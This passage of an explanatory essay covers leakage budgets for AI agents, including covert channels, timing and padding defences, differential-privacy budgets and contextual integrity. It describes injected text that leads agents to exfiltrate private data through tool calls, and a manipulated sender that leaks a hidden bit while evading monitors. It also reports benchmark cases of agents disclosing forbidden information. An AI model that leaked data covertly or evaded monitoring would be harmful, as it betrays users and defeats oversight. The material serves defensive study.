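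In tests by Huang and colleagues, a tool-calling agent's behaviour on ordinary tasks did little to predict whether it would leak private data when asked for it. With DeepSeek as its model, the agent never leaked private data when the prompts contained only the task, but it leaked in every attempt when they also asked for the data in a suitable form. With GPT-4o, the leak rate rose from between 0% and 2% to at least 99%. The attacker wrote the prompts directly in these tests, but outside text can have a similar effect. *Silent Egress* (2026) demonstrates that injected text can cause an agent to send out private data through its tool calls, where checks on its written answers don't detect it.

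Leakage from a hijacked agent should be measured by capacity, because an average over ordinary runs, including a calibrated leakage estimate, doesn't limit what the agent reveals. An attacker who hijacks the agent can rewrite the channel's table and assign each output to a different value of the secret, which raises the maximum leakage to the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Only the program outside the model can then limit leakage, by restricting the outputs or adding noise that the agent can't control.

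This measure is overly strict for an agent that nobody has attacked. A designer could use calibrated leakage estimates while the agent has read only trusted text, and switch to capacity once it reads anything from outside. Many assistants would need to switch almost immediately, because they read email written by other people.

### Why watching the messages isn't enough

Instead of limiting capacity, a designer might monitor the agent and intervene if its messages start to look unusual. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) examines what such monitoring can establish. It considers an unusually well-informed auditor that knows exactly how often an honest agent sends each message in each kind of task, and sees how the recipient responds. The auditor doesn't know which private record lay behind a particular message.

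An auditor provably cannot always determine an agent's total leakage from its tasks and messages alone. Suppose an agent assigns incidents to 16 equally likely routes, which requires 4 bits. Two versions of the agent always choose correctly and produce messages with identical statistics for every route. One reveals 4 bits about the private record and the other reveals 5, but no test on the messages can tell them apart. The auditor can determine the total leakage only if, for every task, either the message or the rest of the private record is fixed.

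An accompanying experiment used a small Qwen model and invented incident records. A manipulated sender revealed one private bit in all 8,192 test rounds, while its routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. Monitors that looked for unusual wording or structure did no better than chance. A monitor with full knowledge of the manipulation scored 0.97 on groups of 16 messages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same monitor scored only 0.54 against another sender, which imitated the honest sender's statistics more closely and still revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

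Restricting the messages worked much better. A program replaced each message with one of 17 standard outputs (the 16 routes and "reject"). The recipient made exactly the same decisions as before, but the private bit became almost impossible to recover. Counting outputs alone gives a limit of log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. Pandey and colleagues prove a much lower limit for information that the task doesn't need. If a private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the correct route is, the number of bits the output reveals about it is at most twice the error rate, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits here. This is because the task determines the correct output, so only errors can carry other information.

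Similarly, only a wrong clinic booking can reveal anything about the door code. If 1% of bookings are wrong, the clinic learns at most 0.02 bits about whether the code is odd or even. A hijacked agent could make more mistakes on purpose. But to leak the door code with all 2 bits of a booking, it would have to ignore the diagnosis and send about three patients in four to the wrong department, which people would notice.

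This lower limit covers only the content of the message. The program must also control when and how often it sends the message, or the agent can use timing and frequency to reveal information.

### Limits in bits per second

Designers of secure operating systems faced this problem decades ago. A program with access to secret files might contain hidden code that works for an outsider, and it could signal to another program, for example by keeping a shared disk busy or idle. The designers were concerned with how much the program could send this way, regardless of how much it normally sent. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies the same principle to agents and holds that any claim about a covert channel must state a capacity. However, it uses test encoders to measure the capacity that remains under its monitor, and a better encoder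 might send more.

The US Department of Defense set numerical guidelines for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985. It classed channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

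Even at the lowest of these rates, a channel could send the door code in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. In a day it could carry 8,640 bits, enough for 433 door codes. The thresholds made more sense for a military archive, which would take years to copy at that speed. A short secret needs a limit on the total number of bits leaked. Spread over a day, the 6.6-bit limit on what the travel site may learn about the code allows only one bit every 3.6 hours.

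### Predicting the timing

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers showed in 2010 that a system can keep its total timing leakage growing far more slowly than its running time. In their method, predictive mitigation, a program queues outgoing messages and releases them on a schedule it sets in advance. As long as a message is waiting at each scheduled time, the timing reveals nothing. If the queue is empty at a scheduled time, the prediction has failed, and an observer learns when it failed. The program then switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the interval between messages.

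Suppose the first interval is one second and the system runs for *T* seconds. Because the intervals double, at most log₂(*T* + 1) schedules fit into that time. Each schedule either fails at one of at most *T* moments or doesn't fail, which makes *T* + 1 possibilities. The timing can therefore reveal at most

log₂(*T* + 1) × log₂(*T* + 1) bits.

That is 269 bits after a day and 620 after a year. This growth is called polylogarithmic because the limit depends on a power of the logarithm of time. A channel that leaked one bit every ten seconds would reveal 8,640 bits in a day and about 3.2 million in a year. But 269 bits is more than 13 times what the door code contains, so slow growth alone doesn't protect a short secret. The designer would also have to limit how many times the schedule may fail.

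The method works best for a system that sends messages steadily, but an agent sends them irregularly. Suppose the assistant asks the user a question in the evening and gets the answer eight hours later. By then the schedule has failed 14 times, and the interval has grown to more than four and a half hours. If the assistant then needs ten messages to arrange the trip, the last one leaves about 42 hours after the user's answer.

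### What padding and batching would cost

Fake messages can fill the gaps and prevent these failures when the observer is an eavesdropper who can't distinguish encrypted fake messages from real ones. They don't work against the clinic, which can read them and would object to a stream of meaningless enquiries.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, collects outgoing requests and sends them at the end of fixed time windows. It also pads outputs to fixed-size blocks and limits how much an agent can send. Its stated aim is to reduce leakage through covert channels to a low, measurable rate, because it can't eliminate the channels.

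With ten-second windows, each request waits five seconds on average. A task with 14 requests, each of which depends on the last reply, would take 70 seconds longer, or seven minutes longer with one-minute windows. Many users might accept a seven-minute delay for a background booking, though not in a live conversation. An observer can still see which windows contain a request. With ten-second windows, this reveals one bit every ten seconds, the lowest rate in the 1985 criteria. Hiding this would require the agent to send a fake request in every empty window, up to 8,640 a day.

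Padding involves a similar choice. If messages range from 1 to 64 kilobytes, padding them all to 64 hides their length completely but makes a 2-kilobyte message 32 times larger. Rounding each length up to the next power of two less than doubles a message's size, but it leaves seven possible sizes, which can carry 2.8 bits per message. An agent could then reveal the door code through the lengths of eight messages.

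Hiding the agent's choice of pages also takes many extra page requests and more running time. Liang and colleagues built a defence that downloads every page linked from the one the agent is reading and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs a different page, the system requests it together with randomly chosen ones. The defence multiplied the number of page requests by 4.3 to 4.5 and the model's running time by about 1.3.

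The defence reduced the hostile website's F1 score on the StackExchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39. The website still found 91% of the true concepts, but only 29% of its guesses were right, down from 87%. In a separate test on one agent, replacing the agent's choices with random ones reduced the score to 0.10, so the defended agent's requests probably still revealed something about the question. A ledger could record the defended choice as zero bits only if the downloads were independent of the user's data, and they stop being independent whenever the agent requests a page it doesn't already have.

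## Choosing the budget: its size, its renewal and whether the amount is the right question

Even if a ledger counts every message, delay and page request correctly, somebody still has to set a limit on the total. For a secret that an observer might guess, the user can choose the highest acceptable chance of a correct guess and calculate the budget from that.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

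Because *L* bits of leakage multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most 2^*L*, the budget in bits is

log₂( highest acceptable chance / chance before any leak ).

The table applies this formula to the door code and the diagnosis. The acceptable chances are examples, and another user might choose different ones.

| Secret and observer | Chance before any leak | Highest acceptable chance | Budget |
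|---|---|---|---|
| Door code, burglar with one try | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.6 bits |
| Door code, burglar with five tries | 5 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 bits |
| Diagnosis, clinic | 12.5% | 50% | 2 bits |
| Diagnosis, travel site | 12.5% | 15% | 0.26 bits |

No single budget works for both secrets. A budget of 6.6 bits would let the travel site learn the whole diagnosis, which contains only 3 bits. A budget of 0.26 bits would protect the diagnosis, but it would block an exact yes-or-no answer about the door code, even though that answer raises a burglar's chance of guessing the code to only 2 in a million. The answer would have to be wrong 40% of the time to fit the budget. Choosing the same acceptable chance of a correct guess for both secrets doesn't work either, because a blind guess at the diagnosis is already right one time in eight.

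The acceptable chance can sometimes be based on what the harm would cost. If a burglary would cost the user $20,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one costs $2 on average, which the user can compare with the value of the assistant's help. It is much harder to put a price on an employer learning a diagnosis. The number of recipients also matters. If 50 websites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the door code, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 1 in 200, even if the sites share no information with each other.

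The same method works for differential privacy, except that ε limits how much the odds can change. To keep every diagnosis at or below 25% likely, ε can be at most 0.85. To keep every door code at or below a 1 in 10,000 chance, ε can be at most 4.6. Large organisations that adopted differential privacy chose their budgets by other methods.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau added noise to the 2020 population tables that states use to draw electoral districts. According to the bureau's *New DAS Phase*, a committee of senior career executives would choose ε. Staff tried different settings on 2010 census data, and the committee based its choice for a set of test tables on more than 600 of these runs (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021).

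The budget rose more than fourfold between the early test tables and the final ones. The last column shows e^ε, the largest factor by which the tables could multiply an observer's odds.

| Tables | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four test sets, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test set, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 times |
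| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million times |

The Census Bureau (2021) explained that it made the last increase after data users asked for more accurate figures on towns, tribal areas, race and ethnicity, and the share of homes that are occupied. The committee refused some requests, such as nearly perfect figures for individual blocks, because granting them would have made the protection unworkable.

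The Bureau therefore started from the accuracy the tables needed and accepted the resulting privacy loss. An ε of 19.61 is a very weak guarantee, but it is a worst-case bound, so the tables may reveal much less about people than it allows. The Bureau also says that the less precise method it used in 2010 no longer works against modern attempts to identify people. Because the budget is too large to guarantee that the new tables protect people well, showing that they do would require tests of actual attacks. The figure also covers only the redistricting tables, and other tables based on the same answers add to the privacy loss.

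### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data such as which emojis people type. The user's device adds noise to the data before sending it. Apple didn't publish its values of ε, so *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) worked them out from the software.

The settings allowed a total ε of 16 a day, even though each item had an ε of only 1 or 2. They permitted two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search item at ε = 1 each. Macs didn't use the links, so their actual maximum was 6 a day. On iPhones with a slightly older configuration, the maximum was 14.

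The device renewed these allowances every day and carried over any unused amount. If someone typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed 20 in ten languages, the device could send ten noisy reports that day and ten the next. A Mac's daily allowances could add up to a total ε of 2,190 in a year, and Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit.

That total matters more when the reports concern the same fact. Suppose a device reported an unchanging yes-or-no fact once a day, using randomised response at ε = 1. Each report would be right 73% of the time, but the majority answer from 31 reports would be right 99.7% of the time. Reports about unrelated words typed on different days reveal much less about any one of them. Apple also attached no user or device identifiers to the reports, which could make them harder to combine. Tang and colleagues left the effect of omitting identifiers for future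 work.

Users couldn't see when the allowance changed. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily maximum by at least 29.

### Chrome's limit on identifying bits

Websites can recognise a returning visitor without cookies by combining details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and time zone, a technique known as fingerprinting. Google proposed a Privacy Budget for its Chrome browser that would have capped how much of this information each site could collect. In Chrome's outline of the proposal, a site that went over the cap could receive errors or noisy values, or lose the ability to store and send data. According to the outline, 3D games and video calls might never fit within a reasonable budget and might need exceptions.

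The proposal did not say how large the budget should be. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021), a critique from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, calculates a limit from the smallest acceptable number of users who share a fingerprint. There are roughly 2³² internet users, so if fingerprints were evenly distributed, 20 bits would divide these users into groups of 4,096 with the same fingerprint. If each user should share a fingerprint with at least 255 others, the limit is 24 bits.

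Browser fingerprints identify some users much more precisely than others. Rescorla cites a study of more than two million users in which 33.6% had a unique fingerprint. A limit based on the average information a fingerprint reveals would leave these users exposed, while one based on each user's actual values would make sites fail more often for people with unusual browsers.

Adding up the bits was another problem. Before a page runs any code, the browser sends every site some details, including the browser version and the user's preferred languages. The entropies Rescorla lists for these details add up to 25.7 bits, which exceeds the 24-bit limit. The true total is lower because the details overlap, as screen height and width do. To calculate it, Google would have needed the joint probabilities of all the details, and it would have had to fingerprint its own users to collect them.

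The cap could also have helped trackers. Suppose a browser has 20 yes-or-no details and lets a site read any ten. On the first visit, a tracker reads ten at random, which uses up the budget. On a later visit, it tries all 20, and only the original ten work. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten details out of 20, so the pattern of working details alone can carry 17.5 bits, although the budget was meant to allow only ten.

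Google never introduced the budget. The UK competition regulator (CMA) said in its report on the last quarter of 2023 that Google was no longer actively considering it. Rescorla had pointed out that no such cap could work unless browsers also hid users' IP addresses, which alone identify many people. Google was developing a feature to hide them, but *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google was retiring it and most of the related projects, citing low adoption and doubts about their value.

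An agent's ledger would avoid some of these difficulties. An assistant can ask the user for a larger budget before it sends a message, which a web page can't easily do while loading. The assistant can also tell which task it is doing, whereas a browser can't tell whether a site needs the screen size for its layout or for tracking. But an agent's ledger would still have to account for overlapping facts and for refusals that themselves reveal information.

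### Renewal and exhaustion

In *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*, Snyder and Livshits, who worked for another browser maker, argue that no lifetime for such a budget would work. A budget that resets every hour or day protects little, while a longer one means that ordinary changes to a website can break the site. They imagine a budget that allows one browser feature every three days. A site that uses one feature on Monday and switches to another on Tuesday stays within the limit on each day, but fails for anyone who visits on both days.

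Agents face the same choice. If the budget never renews, the assistant eventually has to stop or do its work less well, as happened with PLANTWIN's coding tasks. If the budget renews, there is no limit on what recipients can learn over the years. Suppose the assistant may leak 6.6 bits about the door code to the travel site each month. The site's chance of guessing the code can reach 1 in 10,000 after the first month and 1 in 100 after the second. After the third, the site can know the code, even though the assistant never exceeded its monthly limit.

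A shrinking allowance keeps the lifetime total finite, but it soon becomes too small to be useful. A better solution for the door code is to change the code whenever the budget renews. If the user picks a new random code every month, what the site learned about the old one is of no use, and the ledger can safely restart from zero.

A diagnosis can't be replaced in this way, but many disclosures about it repeat earlier ones. Once the clinic knows that the user needs neurology, further neurology bookings reveal nothing more about which of the eight diseases the user has. A ledger that doesn't count repeats can allow these bookings indefinitely without renewing the budget, but it still has to count new information, such as a change of department or how often the user needs appointments.

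### Using up someone else's budget

Outsiders can stop an agent by using up its leakage budget. *Big Bird* (2025) calls this a depletion attack. It studies a proposed browser tool that lets websites take noisy measurements of whether advertisements lead to purchases. Any website can send queries, so an attacker with many domains could use up a user's privacy budget and block honest measurements.

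The assistant would be vulnerable too. Suppose it has 6.6 bits left for the door code, shared among all recipients, and its ledger counts every possible output. Six strangers each email a harmless yes-or-no question. After six replies, 0.6 bits remain, which is too little to choose between two hotels, so the strangers have stopped the trip without learning anything about the code.

Separate budgets would prevent this, but recipients could then combine what they learn, and an attacker could get a fresh budget with each new identity. Snyder and Livshits describe the same dilemma for websites. If each domain has its own budget, a tracker can register ten domains and collect a tenth of the fingerprint through each, but if everything on a page shares one budget, an embedded advertisement can use it up and break the rest of the page.

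*Big Bird* keeps the shared limit and adds quotas within it. Websites can use more of the budget only if the user does more on different sites, and each action can benefit only a limited number of domains. The assistant could similarly reserve 4 bits for tasks that the user starts and leave the other 2.6 for unexpected messages. Strangers could then use up the bits available to other strangers, but not those reserved for the user's tasks. This works only if a program can tell who started a task, and an injected instruction might be mistaken for part of the user's request.

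Asking the user to increase the budget when it runs out wouldn't solve the problem. An attacker could trigger so many requests that the user approves them without reading.

### Whether the amount is the right question

A more basic objection is that privacy depends on whether a disclosure follows the norms of its setting, not on how much information moves. This objection rests on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), which holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a medical consultation. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that describe a flow of information: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes. For example, a patient's history may go to a doctor for treatment but not to an advertiser for marketing.

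Against leakage budgets, the argument runs as follows:

1. A disclosure violates privacy if and only if it breaks the norms of its setting.
2. Whether it breaks them depends on the five features of the flow.
3. A disclosure of any size can have acceptable or unacceptable features.
4. Therefore no limit on size can separate violations from proper disclosures.

Suppose an assistant truthfully tells a user's employer whether the user has epilepsy. The answer reveals at most 1 bit, but the employer had no right to it. The assistant then sends the user's full medical file to the user's neurologist, which is proper. If the file has 50,000 characters and compresses to 1 bit per character, sending it uses 50,000 bits. A budget of 1 bit would allow the answer to the employer but block the file. A budget large enough for the file would also allow 50,000 such answers to the employer.

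The argument works against a single limit for all recipients and purposes, but it doesn't show that amounts are irrelevant, because norms alone don't settle what counts as disclosure. The travel site shouldn't learn about the epilepsy diagnosis, but the assistant has to cancel the hire car, which hints at it. The assistant could do almost nothing if disclosure included any change in how likely the site thinks the diagnosis is, but it could reveal the diagnosis through hints if only a plain statement counted. Somebody therefore has to decide how much the site may be able to infer, and that requires a way to measure it.

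### How agents handle norms

Fu and colleagues tested whether agents follow such norms at work, using 125 simulated office tasks such as reporting to a manager or dealing with a supplier. Each task normally involved four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that they shouldn't get. The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks, depending on the model. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes one task in which an agent negotiating a software renewal gave the supplier the usage figures the supplier needed, but also revealed its own company's negotiating tactics and plans for an acquisition.

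DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the necessary information. Grok-3 had the highest rate and passed on 95%. Ordinary requests could also increase violations. GPT-5's rate nearly doubled when the user pointed it to relevant sources without first removing sensitive ones. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

A budget that only limited the total wouldn't have prevented these failures. If it had room for the four necessary items, and all items were about the same size, an agent could send two necessary items and two forbidden ones and stay within the limit.

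*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 everyday requests involving a user's messages, calendar and lists. Twelve of the agents leaked something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios came from a search for cases that made other models leak, so these rates are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often leaks happen in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything needed in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can be useful and leak far less often. Opus still made crude mistakes. In a test with working apps, the user asked it to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve, including private ones about a vet and a plumber.

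They also tried to reduce the leaks by telling three agents to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. The share of attempted tasks with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which the recipient got everything necessary rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed sensitive text without knowing the task also reduced leaks, but that second share fell to 22.5%. This supports the claim that what an agent should reveal depends on the recipient and the purpose.

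Such instructions don't always work well. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider the roles of sender and recipient, its violation rate fell only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and it passed on less of the necessary information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that a model shouldn't decide what to release within a conversation that an attacker can influence. Its method instead labels each record with its owner and has a program outside the conversation check every release, without setting a leakage budget. In its tests, at most 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

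### Three ways to add context to a budget

A designer can give each recipient a separate budget for each secret. The employer's budget for the diagnosis would be zero, while the neurologist's would cover the whole file. This answers the part of the objection that concerns recipients and types of information. Recipient weights like OCELOT's are less suitable, because they make a forbidden answer use more of the budget but still allow it. But if every budget is either zero or unlimited, the system is just a list of permissions, and measuring leakage adds nothing. Budgets in between are useful when a permitted task unavoidably reveals some private information, as with the hire car.

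Budgets for each recipient don't control the transmission principle. If the neurologist's office passes the diagnosis to the employer, the assistant's ledger doesn't change, because the assistant sent the employer nothing. Only a contract, a law or a technical restriction on the office could prevent that disclosure.

Gain functions can account for what a recipient could do with the information. An employer who might dismiss someone with epilepsy gains more from one bit about epilepsy than from one bit about eczema, so that bit could count for more in the ledger. This answers the complaint that equal amounts of information can do unequal harm. But measuring gain doesn't identify violations, because a recipient's gain can be proper. The neurologist may benefit more from the medical file than anyone else, and a limit on gain alone would block that disclosure first. A nosy colleague may gain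 nothing of value from the diagnosis, but the assistant still shouldn't reveal it.

The ledger could also charge only for what a message reveals beyond an approved release. In Shannon's measure, the charge is

I( secret; everything the recipient sees | approved release ).

If the user has approved telling the clinic the department, a neurology booking uses none of the budget. A message that also names epilepsy uses 1 bit, for the information that the department doesn't already reveal. If the user approves sending the neurologist the medical file, its 50,000 bits don't count against the budget, but including the door code uses 19.9 bits. ADLER's guessing bound similarly starts from what the approved public view already reveals.

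This is the strongest reply, because proper disclosures no longer count against the budget, however large they are. The budget limits only what leaks alongside them, and for the employer it can still be zero. But somebody has to decide which releases to approve, and people don't always agree. Fu and colleagues asked people to check which items were necessary and which were sensitive, and the answers matched the benchmark's labels 82.5% to 95% of the time. Goel and Gurevych note that such judgements can vary between cultures, organisations and individual users.

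A release may also concern someone other than the person who approves it. If the user approves sending the sister's message to the neurologist, its mention of the father's seizures doesn't count against the budget, even if he would have objected.
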